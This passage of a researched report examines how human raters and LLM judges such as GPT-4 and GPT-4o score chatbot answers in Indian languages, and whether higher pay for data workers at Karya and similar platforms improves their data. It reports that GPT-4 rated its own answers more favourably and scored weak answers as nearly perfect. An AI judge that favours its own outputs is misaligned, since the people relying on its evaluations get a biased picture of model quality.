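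Disagreement between people and GPT-4 may not matter much to a developer choosing between 30 models, because the two put about 88 per cent of pairs of models in the same order when they ranked them by pairwise comparison. It matters far more to someone deciding whether a model is good enough to use at all. In Bengali, workers gave answers from the small model Gemma 7B an average of 0.4 out of 5, while GPT-4 gave the same answers 4.25.

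Part of that difference may come from the instructions. Workers had to mark an answer as hallucinated if it contained even one incorrect statement. GPT-4's instructions defined a hallucination as something that departs from the information in the input, but the input was only a short question. A model judge following this definition literally could fail to mark a false answer as hallucinated. The wording doesn't explain why GPT-4 also rated Gemma's Bengali as nearly perfect when the workers found it close to unreadable.

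GPT-4 was kind to itself as well. Its average rank among 11 models was 1.4 places better when it did the judging. The Bengali ratings show how this can hide a real improvement. The ratings use the *Elo* system from chess, in which the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins:

> expected share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−rating gap ÷ 400))

The workers rated the newer GPT-4o 205 points above GPT-4, so it should win about 76 per cent of comparisons between the two. When GPT-4 was the judge, the gap was 6 points, so each model should win about half the time.

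People had biases too. They favoured longer answers slightly more than GPT-4 did. They also liked some answers partly for their style, such as good formatting and colloquial language, which can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

HEALTH-PARIKSHA gives the best evidence in favour of model judges. GPT-4o and the workers ranked the five models in the same order in English, Hindi, Kannada and Tamil. They differed only in Telugu, which had just 14 questions. GPT-4o wasn't lenient here either, and its average score was usually a little lower than the workers'.

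The reference answer probably explains much of this success. Judging whether two texts mean the same thing takes less medical or cultural knowledge than judging whether advice is good. GPT-4 had also written the reference answers, and the study left out any question where a doctor had changed GPT-4's answer. The result therefore applies best to routine questions with a known answer, and someone still has to pay a doctor to approve that answer.

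People and model judges agreed far less on Samiksha, which had no reference answers. People's scores correlated at only about 0.13 with those of the two model judges, GPT-4o and the Indian model Sarvam-M, whose scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other. The models gave nearly every answer top marks, while people deducted points for missing information, awkward language and small factual errors. All the judges ranked Llama 3.1 last of the three models being evaluated. People ranked Qwen3 first overall, as did Sarvam-M, which placed it above its own answers, while GPT-4o ranked Sarvam-M first.

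### Could the disagreement be noise?

The workers' scores in Samiksha could have varied more because the workers were less careful. People get tired, and one person may choose "somewhat" where another would choose "yes". This would lower the correlation between their scores and those of any judge, however good. Random mistakes could also explain part of why people gave lower scores, since a mistake about a perfect answer can only lower its score.

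Hamna and colleagues don't report in their main analysis how well people agreed with one another, which is the most useful figure for answering this objection. But it is possible to work out how noisy the scores would have to be:

> observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of people's scores × reliability of the model's scores)

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers. Suppose it was 0.5 for people, roughly matching their agreement in PARIKSHA, and 0.4 for the model judges, matching their correlation with each other. An observed correlation of 0.13 would then imply a true correlation of 0.29, which is still weak. For the true correlation to be 0.6, about 88 per cent of the variation in people's scores would have to be noise.

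When Watts and colleagues showed PARIKSHA's workers some pairs of answers a second time in reverse order, the workers gave the same verdict more than 90 per cent of the time. Workers who clicked at random would have done so about a third of the time.

The disagreements between workers and model judges in Samiksha are also hard to explain by the workers' lack of expertise alone. Workers found accuracy the hardest quality to judge because they weren't medical experts, yet their scores matched the model judges' most closely on accuracy. The scores matched least on helpfulness, where a worker who has looked after an elderly parent may be a better judge than a language model of which advice a family would follow.

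Experts have also found model judges too generous. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had GPT-4o mark answers to a Polish legal exam that a human committee had also marked. GPT-4o consistently gave higher scores and largely overlooked the legal and logical weaknesses that the committee pointed out. It had the correct legal analysis to compare with, so a reference answer doesn't always help when a task needs long and careful reasoning.

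*UPDESH* (Chitale, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) found more mixed results in about 10,000 ratings by native speakers of five Indian languages. GPT-4o agreed well with the speakers on whether a text was toxic, but less well on whether the language sounded plausible. The agreement on toxicity is weak evidence that GPT-4o judges it well, because the texts came from harmless prompts and almost none were toxic.

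Karya sells human evaluation and would lose work if model judges were good enough. Its staff also co-wrote both PARIKSHA and the Samiksha paper, which is a reason to want independent replications, though both papers also report where the model judges did well.

### Newer judges and the work that remains

These studies used GPT-4, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M as judges, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026. A current model should catch many more of the false facts and grammatical mistakes that GPT-4 missed. The 87 per cent figure therefore applies to a judge that few developers would choose today.

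It is less obvious how much a better judge would agree with people about helpfulness. *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which helped to design Samiksha, gives the example of a woman who tells a chatbot, in a mix of Hindi and English, that her husband sometimes hits her. She doesn't want him to go to jail and asks how to stay safe. The chatbot answers in English and tells her which law lets her complain to an official. CIP suggests two better answers, both in her own mix of languages. One, informed by a helpline counsellor's experience, offers her a confidential phone line. The other, which draws on legal nonprofits in South India, explains that a court can order her husband not to hurt her without sending him to prison. A strong model judge could probably rate both above the chatbot's answer, but it might not correctly predict whether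 women in her position would dare to call.

Researchers could test this by having a current model score Samiksha's answers again, since the answers and human scores already exist. A higher correlation with the human scores would show that the old judges caused much of the disagreement. If it stayed near 0.13, researchers would need to examine the workers' scores more closely, perhaps by having five people and a doctor judge the same hundred answers.

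Even a good model judge needs people to check it from time to time, especially in a new language or subject. Hamna and colleagues suggest a hybrid in which model judges rank large numbers of answers and people examine the most important or risky ones. By contrast, OpenAI's IndQA tests models in 12 Indian languages by grading their responses against criteria and ideal answers that experts defined, according to IBM's *Can your AI reason across the Indic language spectrum?*. Experts do most of the work once, before any model is tested, which may leave little for ordinary speakers to do.

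A hybrid would also change the fair piece rate, because a model judge would handle the easy comparisons and leave people the ones that take longest. A worker paid 20 rupees for a typical three-minute Samiksha task would make 400 rupees an hour. If the remaining tasks took six minutes each, the same piece rate would give her 200. Buyers using a hybrid would have to time the tasks again and raise the piece rate.

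### Agriculture and law

Since the study of health questions, Samiksha had grown by January 2026 to more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and six subjects, with over 100,000 evaluations, according to CIP. The organisers also showed experts a sample of the workers' evaluations, and CIP says the experts agreed with the workers about the quality of the answers. This is the right kind of check on the objection about noise, but CIP does not say how closely they agreed.

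When Anthropic opened its Bengaluru office in early 2026, it announced that it was working with Karya and CIP on evaluations in areas such as agriculture and law. Experts from Indian nonprofits, including Digital Green for farming and Adalat AI for law, are taking part. Anthropic wants to use the results to improve its Claude models in Indian languages, and intends to publish the evaluations so others can use them. Karya also lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the organisations it worked with in 2025.

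Judging answers on these subjects takes both ordinary users and experts. A farmer can tell whether advice about a sick crop is clear and whether she could afford to follow it, but she may not know if the recommended dose of pesticide is safe. A tenant can say whether an answer about eviction makes sense to him, but a lawyer has to check that it states the law correctly.

Adalat AI already has some experience of expert evaluation. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?*, Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) had lawyers grade long answers to an Indian Supreme Court exam without knowing who or what had written them. The best models often matched top candidates on objective exams, but none beat the best human on the long answers. Anthropic supports Adalat AI's national WhatsApp helpline for people with court cases, which runs on Claude, so Adalat AI is not a wholly independent tester of Claude. Anthropic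 intends to publish the evaluations, which would let outsiders check whether the questions were hard enough.

None of the partners' announcements gives a piece rate, task time or hourly wage for this work. Anthropic says it believes in fair pay but hasn't said what the farmers, speakers and lawyers earn here. If the larger Samiksha project paid 20 rupees for each of its 100,000 evaluations, the total was about 2 million rupees, or roughly $23,000. At five minutes per evaluation, that would be 240 rupees an hour. *These Indian Workers Are Teaching Robots How to Be Human* (Pereira, 2026) puts the going rate for filming household chores at about 250 rupees an hour, so judging legal or medical advice may pay no better than filming chores.

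More of this work is likely. Anthropic plans to open an AI lab in India in early 2027 with public and nonprofit partners, and agriculture is one of its subjects, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic to set up India lab to apply AI to citizen services* (2026). When Anthropic releases the agriculture and law evaluations, it could include the price of each task and the median time people took, so that readers can calculate the wage instead of guessing it from a rounded number of minutes.

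## Whether higher pay produces better data

People who argue for fair pay often add that it gets buyers better data, which would offset some of the cost of higher wages. Experiments support the claim of better data for some tasks, mainly those where workers make fewer mistakes when they take more care. On other tasks, higher pay made little difference, and clearer instructions or better training look like a better use of the money.

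Pay could affect quality in several ways:

- *Effort*: a better-paid worker may read more slowly, or look up a fact she would otherwise guess.
- *Recruitment*: a higher rate may attract more skilled people.
- *Retention*: people who have learned the task may stay.
- *Fairness*: workers who feel cheated may do as little as they can get away with.
- *Cheating*: a higher price makes it more tempting to lie about where one lives, or to paste in a chatbot's answer.

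In many experiments, people learn what they will earn only after they have accepted the task. This makes the comparison between pay levels fair, but it leaves out any effect of pay on who signs up.

### Does more money buy more care?

*Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* describes the best-known early study of this question. In 2009, Mason and Watts had Mechanical Turk workers do tasks such as putting images in order and finding words among jumbled letters. Workers on higher rates did more tasks but did not do them better. They also thought the work was worth more, so they may have felt no better rewarded than workers on lower rates.

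Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, got a different result. They hid 20 spelling mistakes in an article and offered 1,000 US workers $0.50 each to look for them. They then told some workers, chosen at random, that they would get another $1 whatever they did, and others that they would get it only if they found 75 per cent of the mistakes that other people found. Both groups found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus, so tripling the pay raised the share of mistakes found by 6.5 percentage points. Many workers missed the conditional bonus, so the average worker in that group cost $0.97 instead of $1.50.

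Ho and colleagues also told some workers that finding a single mistake would guarantee their $0.50. Among workers offered no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it. Fear of rejection seems to have had about as much effect as tripling the pay. A buyer can use that fear to get careful work for low pay, so good data is weak evidence that the workers earned a fair wage.

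The two studies' results may differ because Mason and Watts's workers could go on to another task, whereas Ho's workers did only one. When another task is always waiting, a higher piece rate also increases the earnings a worker loses by taking an extra minute to be careful. A worker paid $0.30 per comparison loses three times as much by slowing down as one paid $0.10.

The size of a bonus matters up to a point. In a follow-up by Ho and colleagues, a bonus of 5 cents did almost nothing, but across the range they tested, workers found 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* found no difference between bonuses of different sizes, but even the smallest was four times the base pay. It did find that work improved when the bonus rose from one task to the next and got worse when it fell. A buyer who cuts the rate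 halfway through a project should therefore expect worse work.

Bonuses can also reward workers for agreeing on a wrong answer. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) describes a comparison of many payment schemes in which the two best raised the average number of correct answers, 2.08, by almost half an answer. One of them penalised workers who disagreed with others. If a buyer used that scheme to evaluate health advice, a worker who was alone in noticing a dangerous mistake would lose money for pointing it out.

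### When effort doesn't help

Ho and colleagues then tried three other tasks. When workers judged whether pairs of pictures were identical, those offered $1.50 did better than those offered $0.50, and those offered $0.50 plus a $1 accuracy bonus did best. But bonuses made no clear difference when 220 people transcribed handwriting or when 400 people transcribed short recordings of speakers with strong accents.

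Workers already got 95 per cent of the words right in the handwriting task, so there was little room for improvement. Accuracy on the recordings was only 75 per cent, but workers who spent longer on them were no more accurate, and higher pay won't help someone make out a word in an unfamiliar accent.

Ho and colleagues explain these results with a simple model of what a worker weighs up:

> expected gain = base pay × chance of acceptance + bonus × chance of earning it − cost of effort

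Higher pay improves the work only on tasks where extra effort noticeably raises one of the two chances. Ho and colleagues call these tasks *effort-responsive*. A buyer can test for this by running a small pilot at a fixed rate and checking whether people who take longer do better. The results can be misleading, since some people are slow because they are careful and others because they are struggling.

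### Clear rules or a bonus?

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested both pay and instructions. They recruited 307 people on Prolific to judge whether building entrances in 100 photographs were barrier-free for a wheelchair user. One group got detailed rules that ruled out steps, allowed a doorstep of up to 2 centimetres and required a handrail on any ramp. Another got a vaguer version of these rules. The third was told only that a wheelchair user must be able to get in without help. Within each group, the researchers offered some people, chosen at random, a £3 bonus on top of the £4.50 base pay if at least 8 of 10 randomly chosen answers were right.

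| | Accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| General standard | 74.9% | 2.56 |
| Detailed rules | 85.6% | 2.95 |
| No bonus | 78.2% | 2.47 |
| Bonus | 80.1% | 3.14 |

The vaguer rules raised accuracy only to 76.8 per cent. The detailed rules therefore improved accuracy far more than the bonus did, and they added less time. But the comparison is biased towards the detailed rules, because one of the researchers had used them to decide which answers were correct. A worker given only the general standard could be marked wrong for accepting a ramp without a handrail, although nobody had told her that handrails mattered. The gain is real for a buyer who needs workers to apply a fixed definition, but it is less relevant to a chatbot comparison in which the buyer wants the worker's own opinion.

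The bonus made a statistically significant difference only for people who had the detailed rules, which makes sense because a bonus can't help people follow rules they haven't seen.

The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of raising low wages. Participants apparently received £4.50 for under five minutes' work, or more than £57 an hour, although the instructions for the bonus groups described the £4.50 as an hourly rate. Anyone who believed the instructions would have expected about 35p for the task, so the £3 bonus was very large for a gain of two percentage points. In *Better pay, clearer guidance* (2025), Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen argue that developers have an economic reason to invest in both pay and instructions, but their figures support investing in instructions much more strongly.

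### Pay and effort in India

Most of these workers lived in rich countries. Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig (2015) studied Mechanical Turk workers in India, and objected that earlier experiments had mostly compared rates too low to matter to workers. They set pay around the Indian minimum wage and found that pay directly affected data quality, which they measured by checking survey responses for inattention. Even with the best payment strategy, the Indian data was worse than the American data. If the survey was in English, language may explain part of that gap, but it would not hold back a Kannada speaker evaluating Kannada.

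*The motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives* (Medvedev, Davenport and colleagues, 2024) seems at first to point the other way. The researchers asked people to say whether images showed buildings and let them stop early without losing their base pay. Some got one extra cent for every 20 images, while others got a message about what most participants do. In the United States, those offered the extra cent rated 48.1 per cent more images than those who got the message. In India the difference was only 1.6 per cent.

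This does not mean that Indian workers care little about pay. The payment was only a cent for 20 images, and Medvedev and colleagues counted how many images people rated, not how many they got right. The two samples also came from different platforms. In another of their experiments, 2,065 bilingual Indians saw the task in either Hindi or English, and money outperformed the message by 27 per cent in Hindi and 52 per cent in English. The results are a good reason not to assume that an effect measured in the United States will be the same size in India. None of these experiments offered villagers several times the local minimum wage to judge answers in their own language, which is the case that matters most for Karya.

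### Who signs up and who comes back

Very low pay can leave a buyer with hardly any workers. *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* reports that a learning task offering $0.25 recruited one person in 12 hours. Paying more fills a project faster, but it doesn't guarantee better workers. It doesn't guarantee a varied group either, as Karya's WhatsApp pilot showed.

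The evidence that higher pay keeps workers is stronger than the evidence that it improves their data. In *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research*, Auer, Behrend and colleagues (2021) paid 359 US workers to spend half an hour on questionnaires and invited them back six weeks later to do it again. Total pay for both rounds ranged from $1 to $10. Better-paid workers answered personality questions more consistently, but most other measures of quality showed no clear effect. Workers passed about 4.5 of 5 attention checks on average, so there was little room to improve.

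Return rates differed much more, with 7 of 40 people coming back in the lowest-paid group and 28 of 40 in the highest-paid group. The researchers posted the offers at different times over several months and workers chose whether to accept, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But if the rates are even roughly right, low pay can be expensive for a buyer who trains people. If training costs $120 per worker, for example, the buyer spends about $171 for each worker who returns for the next project when 70 per cent do, and $667 when 18 per cent do.

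Workers who stay may still work less carefully if they resent the rate. Medical Xpress' *Rationalizations by low-paid microworkers raise questions of ethics, rigor* (2018) reports a Penn State finding that lower-paid workers were more likely to reduce their effort. One worker quoted in *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* said that people aim for a decent hourly wage, so they will probably "rush through" an underpaid task. But workers surveyed for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* preferred reliable, reasonable pay to very high pay that they might not get. A buyer that combines a low base rate with large bonuses may therefore put off the workers it wants to keep.

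### Fraud and pasted answers

Better-paid work also attracts people who don't qualify for it, such as those who apparently sent Sony other people's photographs. Some people lie about their location because many buyers accept only US workers. *Anomalous responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2021) reports a survey of Indian workers in which 3 per cent claimed to be in the United States and 26 per cent passed questions used to detect foreign workers. Workers reported their location more honestly when the researchers dropped the US requirement and accepted only people with Amazon's "Master" status.

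Chatbots have made a different kind of cheating easy. Suppose a careful comparison takes three minutes and pays $0.20, so an honest worker earns $4 an hour. A worker who pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its verdict might finish in 30 seconds and earn $24 an hour.

Doubling the piece rate doubles the gain from pasting, but it also gives the worker more to lose if the buyer catches her. A worker who expects months of work at $8 an hour, where other jobs pay $1, has much more reason not to risk her account than someone on a two-day project. Higher pay is therefore more likely to deter pasting when the work is long-term and the buyer checks for it.

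Verdicts pasted from a chatbot are worse for a buyer of evaluations than random clicks, which add noise. Pasted verdicts make people seem to agree with model judges, so the buyer may conclude that it no longer needs people. In the Samiksha evaluations, workers' scores barely correlated with the model judges' scores, which would be surprising if many workers had copied from similar chatbots. Karya asked workers in its evaluations to give a spoken reason, which makes pasting slower, though a worker can still read a chatbot's explanation aloud.

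### Training and screening

In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) aimed to pay workers at least $15 an hour and varied how they managed them. Workers read a passage and wrote multiple-choice questions that people could answer but that were difficult for language models. One randomly assigned group just wrote questions. Another had a tutorial and three practice rounds with expert feedback, and the experts kept only the best writers after each stage.

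The researchers measured difficulty by how far a language model scored below people on questions where all the human checkers agreed. The gap was 7.0 percentage points on questions from untrained writers and 13.9 on questions from trained writers. Each question from the trained writers cost $3.76, compared with $1.75 for the untrained writers, mostly because the researchers paid for practice work that they threw away. Replacing the experts with other workers raised the cost to $5 per question and worked less well. Asking untrained writers to explain their questions hardly helped.

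Only a fifth of the people who finished the tutorial reached the final round, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training from the effect of selection. The checkers agreed unanimously on 58 per cent of the trained group's questions, compared with 71 per cent of the untrained group's, so some of the trained group's questions may have been more confusing and not just harder.

Screening alone can be cheap. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, tested 200 workers who wanted to judge summaries of documents. Dropping the 62 who failed an attention check raised agreement, corrected for chance, from 0.25 to 0.41. A second, longer test left 12 workers, at a total cost of $514, or about $43 each. They agreed with one another more than three researchers did on the same task, but matched expert judgements less well than hoped. Workers can agree because they share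 a mistake, so screening for agreement may not produce accurate data.

The price was low partly because the workers bore some of the cost. The first test paid $1, or about $2 an hour, and 174 of the 200 people did not go beyond it.

### Karya's error rate

Kalika Bali, a linguist at Microsoft Research, told TIME in 2023 that Karya's relatively high wages "percolate down to the quality of the data". She said the data she received from Karya typically had an error rate below 1 per cent, and that this was almost never true of other data. Bali is well placed to judge the data because she works with it, but she is also an unpaid member of Karya's oversight board, which gives her a reason to think well of it.

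Even if the error rate is below 1 per cent, that doesn't show that higher pay is the cause, because Bali did not compare Karya's workers with similar people who did the same task for less. Reading a sentence aloud is easy for a fluent speaker, who can record it again if she stumbles. Karya also checks the recordings. If 5 per cent contained a mistake and Karya caught 85 per cent of those, only about 0.8 per cent of the recordings the client received would contain one. The low error rate could therefore be the result of good checking of fairly ordinary work.

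Karya's pay may still have helped, because its bonus for accurate recordings was much like the conditional bonus that worked in Ho and colleagues' study. But if it is the bonus that improves quality, a lower base rate might produce equally good recordings. In the study that led to Karya, villagers in Amale made usable recordings for one rupee per sentence, about half the base rate in the Karnataka project.

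Karya could test Bali's claim on its next evaluation project by raising the piece rate for a random half of the workers and comparing both groups' original answers, before any corrections, with those of experts. Nobody would earn less than usual. The result would also apply to judging chatbot answers, for which the evidence from speech recordings is a poor guide.

### Fewer judgements at higher pay

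A buyer with a fixed wage budget who pays *k* times as much per judgement can afford only 1/*k* as many. Whether this is worth it depends on how much more accurate the judgements become.

Suppose workers compare answers from two models, A and B, with no ties allowed, and each worker is right with probability *p*. If A's answer is truly better on a share *q* of the questions, the share of verdicts for A will be:

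> share of verdicts for A = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

Subtracting one half from both sides gives:

> A's observed lead over 50% = (2p − 1) × A's true lead over 50%

Workers' mistakes therefore shrink A's measured lead. If A is better on 55 per cent of questions and workers are right 70 per cent of the time, A wins only 52 per cent of judgements. The random error in that figure falls with the square root of the number of judgements, so a lead half as large takes four times as many judgements to detect. The information in each judgement is proportional to (2p − 1)², where p is the workers' accuracy. This is 0.16 at 70 per cent accuracy and 0.49 at 85 per cent, so each judgement provides about three times as much information at the higher accuracy.

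For example, $200 buys 1,000 judgements at $0.20 or 333 at $0.60. If the $0.20 judgements were 70 per cent accurate, they would show A ahead by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.6. If the $0.60 judgements were 85 per cent accurate, they would show A ahead by 3.5 points, with a standard error of 2.7. The lead is about 1.3 times its standard error in both cases, so the buyer learns about as much at either rate, but workers earn three times as much per task at the higher one.

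The table shows how accurate workers must become, starting from 70 per cent, for a pay rise to cover its own cost.

| Pay per judgement | If wages are the whole cost | If wages are a fifth of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 74.5% | 71.0% |
| 2 times | 78.3% | 71.9% |
| 3 times | 84.6% | 73.7% |
| 4 times | 90.0% | 75.3% |

In the last column, each judgement is assumed to have other costs too, such as writing the question and checking the verdict. Tripling the wage then raises the total cost by only 40 per cent, so a small gain in accuracy justifies it. If most of the other costs are fixed, the buyer may not need to cut the number of judgements.

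When wages are the only cost, few of the experiments report gains large enough to justify a big pay rise. If the results of Laux and colleagues carried over to comparisons, their bonus would add about 14 per cent to the information in each judgement, but it would raise the wage bill by a third even if only half the workers earned it. Their detailed rules would double the information and take 15 per cent more of the workers' time.

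The formula assumes a close contest in which workers make mistakes independently and favour neither model. If they prefer longer answers and one model writes longer ones, buying more judgements only makes the buyer more confident in a biased result. The formula also applies only to the overall comparison between two models. When each answer has to be judged correctly, workers' accuracy matters more. A majority of three independent workers at 70 per cent accuracy is right 78 per cent of the time, and a majority of five is right 84 per cent, still slightly worse than one worker at 85 per cent.

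Buyers also seldom know how accurate their workers are, and accuracy can differ from the rate at which workers agree. With two options, two independent workers who are each right 82 per cent of the time agree on only about 70 per cent of comparisons.

### Which tasks reward higher pay

Applied to evaluation work, these results suggest different uses for extra money. The entries below are informed guesses, because the experiments used other tasks.

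| Task | What probably limits quality | Best use of extra money |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two long answers | Time spent reading | Higher pay, with checks on accuracy |
| Looking for false statements | Time spent searching | Higher pay, with checks on accuracy |
| Labelling against a fixed definition | Knowing the definition | Detailed rules |
| Judging whether Kannada sounds natural | Command of the language | Screening |
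| Judging medical or legal advice | Expert knowledge | Hiring experts |
| Writing difficult test questions | Practice and feedback | Training |
| Any task that lasts for months | Losing trained workers | Higher, steady pay |

The comparisons in *PARIKSHA* are a good candidate for higher pay, because workers could reach $5 an hour only by rushing. But raising the piece rate alone would leave them with the same reason to hurry. Paying by the hour would remove that reason, although the buyer would then need another way to identify workers who do very little.

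A buyer can also mix in items with known answers and pay a bonus for getting them right. When Nangia and colleagues hired people to check the finished questions, one in ten of the questions had an answer that experts had agreed on, and workers earned an extra $0.50 for every three out of four of these they got right. This method needs a known answer, so it works for a question about a safe dose of medicine but not for one about which answer a worried mother would find kinder.

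## What the work changes in workers' lives

Higher pay can improve a buyer's data but change little for the workers if the tasks run out after a few hours. The villagers TIME met in Karnataka in 2023 each earned just under $50, including bonuses, for about six hours of recordings. That is around $8 an hour, but by then they had finished every task on the project. Spread over a year, their earnings come to about 320 rupees a month. One of them earned more than that for a day in the fields. Someone on Karnataka's current rural minimum wage of about $1 an hour would earn the same total in six working days.

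The money was still useful. Chandrika had 184 rupees ($2.25) in her bank account before she started, and she planned to put some of her wages towards a large loan her family had taken out for her sister's medical treatment. A student needed money for books and bus fares. Rajamma M., whose work as a COVID-19 surveyor had run out, also valued what she learned about tuberculosis from the project. But $50 wasn't enough to pay off a medical debt, and nobody in the village could count on earning another $50 the next month.

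### A month of phone work in West Bengal

The best evidence on what a longer job does comes from a randomised trial in and around Kolkata. *Bringing Work Home* (Ho, Jalota and Karandikar, 2024) reports the results. (Lisa Ho is not the Ho who tested bonuses for finding spelling mistakes.) The researchers used a training course to recruit women from 1,670 households who had no paid work and were not looking for any. They didn't mention jobs during recruitment, so the sample isn't limited to women who were keen to work. The women were 30 on average, 93 per cent were married, and 69 per cent had never worked for pay. Only 36 per cent said they had the final say on whether they took a job.

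The researchers offered 1,250 of the women, chosen at random, a month of part-time work on Karya's app. Most tasks involved reading a short sentence aloud in Hindi or Bangla. In harder ones, the women read a sentence backwards or first found it in a paragraph. Each of the 4,000 tasks paid up to one rupee, depending on accuracy, so a woman could earn up to 4,000 rupees (about $50). That was about a third of the average monthly household income in the study.

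At one rupee per task, a worker would have had to finish one every nine seconds to earn $5 an hour. One of the slowest women, who needed about 12 hours for 1,000 tasks, earned at most 83 rupees an hour, or about $1. According to Ho and colleagues, Karya had used this rate before in similar places, and it was close to what job sites advertised for data annotators in India. The trial is therefore evidence about phone work at ordinary pay rather than at the rate Karya advertises.

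The offers differed in where and how the women could work:

| Job offered | Share who started work |
|---|---|
| In a nearby office | 15% |
| At home, fixed hours, no children beside them | 29% |
| At home, own hours, no children beside them | 29% |
| At home, fixed hours, children allowed | 46% |
| At home, own hours, children allowed | 48% |

Working at home doubled the share of women who started the job, and being able to look after children while working added another 16 to 19 percentage points. Choosing their own hours made almost no difference. Even so, about half the women did not start the most flexible job. Higher pay may not make much difference either. In a related experiment in Mumbai, Jalota and Ho raised the monthly wage offered from 5,000 to 24,000 rupees, and the share of women who took the job rose by only 7 percentage points. A woman whose family expects her to stay at home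 may gain more from an ordinary wage earned there than from a high wage in an office.

Working at home also made the women slower. After some women had accepted the office job, the researchers unexpectedly let a random half of them work from home. These women took about 20 per cent longer per task than those who stayed in the office and were 4 per cent less accurate, apparently because of interruptions. Under a piece rate, the worker bears most of this loss. If she earned 100 rupees an hour in the office, she would earn about 83 at home.

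Two to three months after the final survey, Ho and colleagues offered every woman another month-long job, either on the app or making things such as masks and jewellery. Women whose first offer had been more flexible than the second were 5 percentage points more likely to start the second job, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Among women whose second offer was an office job, a more flexible first offer raised the share who started from 19 to about 27 per cent.

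However, the same researchers offered the second job, in an office close to home with only female staff. Some women may have accepted because they had learned they could trust the researchers to pay. The result doesn't show that a month on the app helps women find work with another employer.

The offers also made women with more traditional views than the median slightly less traditional, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Children whose mothers had received an offer were 9 percentage points more likely to say that their father had helped at home. But the offers had no clear effect on how much say women had in household decisions, how well they slept, or how often they felt worried or happy. Perhaps one could not expect more from a single month's work worth at most $50.

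On its website, Karya credits the trial with a "3x increase in take-up of formal jobs" among women who could work flexibly from home. The multiple is right (48 per cent against 15 per cent), but the jobs were temporary piece-rate tasks done on a phone, not formal employment. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, calls them digital gig work. An older Karya page calls them short-term data entry, which is more accurate than "formal jobs", although the women were recording speech. A funder could take the newer wording to mean that Karya moves women into regular employment, which the trial didn't offer.

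### Trials without results so far

In *Jobs of the Future and Gender Norms in India*, Bhowmick (2025) planned to test whether the content of Karya's tasks can also change workers' attitudes. For three to four weeks, 1,230 married workers would spend about 15 minutes a day reading, transcribing and labelling images. One group would get material that subtly challenges ideas such as the man as breadwinner. A second would get the same material and be told that it is meant to make them think about gender inequality. A third would get neutral content.

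Workers may tell an employer what they think it wants to hear, so the trial also measures what they do. For example, men say whether they would refer their wives to Karya, and workers check a colleague's work without knowing that the researcher has assigned the colleague's gender at random. Translation can also distort survey answers. In a pilot in the city of Ranchi, Bhowmick asked men whether they valued their wives' opinions on major purchases, but the translation led them to think she was asking whether they needed their wives' permission.

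The results are apparently not out yet. The trial's registry entry, last updated on 31 July 2026, lists no paper, and Karya says the results are "coming soon". The design raises a question about consent, because people in the first group do not know that their paid tasks are meant to change their views. A university ethics committee approved the study, and it is hard to test the effect of a hidden message without hiding the message. A platform that did the same thing outside a study, to workers who need the money, would be much harder to defend.

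Another trial could show whether high pay makes it harder for women to get phone work. *Gender Competition and Norms around Women's Work* (Oh, 2024) describes a plan to offer Karya jobs in 150 villages in Bihar, one of India's poorest states, and none in 25 others. In some villages only women could take the jobs, in some only men could, and in the rest each household would choose who does. One or two hours of tasks would pay slightly more than a man's daily wage for unskilled work in high-wage villages, and less than a woman's in low-wage villages.

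*Pre-analysis Plan* (Moore, Oh and colleagues, 2024), written for the Bihar trial, includes the hypothesis that men who want a well-paid job for themselves will express more conservative views about women working. If they do, raising pay without reserving places for women could push women out. The trial's registry entry, dated November 2024, has no results.

### A steady job in Nairobi

Sama's trial in Kenya tested something much closer to ordinary employment. In *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021) followed 1,115 young people who had applied for Sama's free ten-day course in digital work. The researchers randomly assigned 281 to a control group with no place on the course, 286 to the course alone, and 548 to the course and a referral for a job at Sama.

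Entry-level workers at Sama, whose work included tagging and annotating images, received an average of $301 a month, including benefits, for about 22 nine-hour shifts. That is roughly $1.50 an hour, but it was 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage. Workers stayed for about 25 months on average.

About two and a half years after joining the study, people with a referral earned 37 per cent more than the control group and were 10 percentage points less likely to be unemployed. Most of the gain came from working 22 per cent more hours, as their earnings per hour were only about 12 per cent higher. Women with a referral earned 60 per cent more than the control group, compared with 26 per cent more for men. Only about half the people with a referral ever worked at Sama, so the effect on those who did was probably about twice as large.

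The course alone brought no significant gain. After 16 months, people who had taken it were earning slightly less than the control group, perhaps because some were waiting for digital jobs. The men later caught up, but the women did not. Karya Learn and similar training programmes may therefore do little for people who can't get work afterwards.

About a fifth of the final interviews took place after Kenya introduced COVID restrictions, when Sama's staff could work from home and many other people lost income. The results were similar without those interviews. A more important limit is that Atkin and colleagues compared jobs at Sama with whatever else people could find, not with better-paid jobs at Sama. Their results are a good argument for steady work but do not justify low wages. They also provide little evidence about the harm from disturbing content that some of Sama's workers later described.

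By July 2026, the average person on Karya had earned $22 in total. An entry-level worker at Sama in Nairobi received about 14 times as much in a single month, even though Sama paid less than a third of Karya's advertised hourly rate. Living in Nairobi costs more than living in an Indian village, and Karya presents its work as a supplement to other income. Still, the number of hours a job provides is a better first guide to how much it will change a worker's life than the hourly rate.

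### Karya's 25.8 per cent

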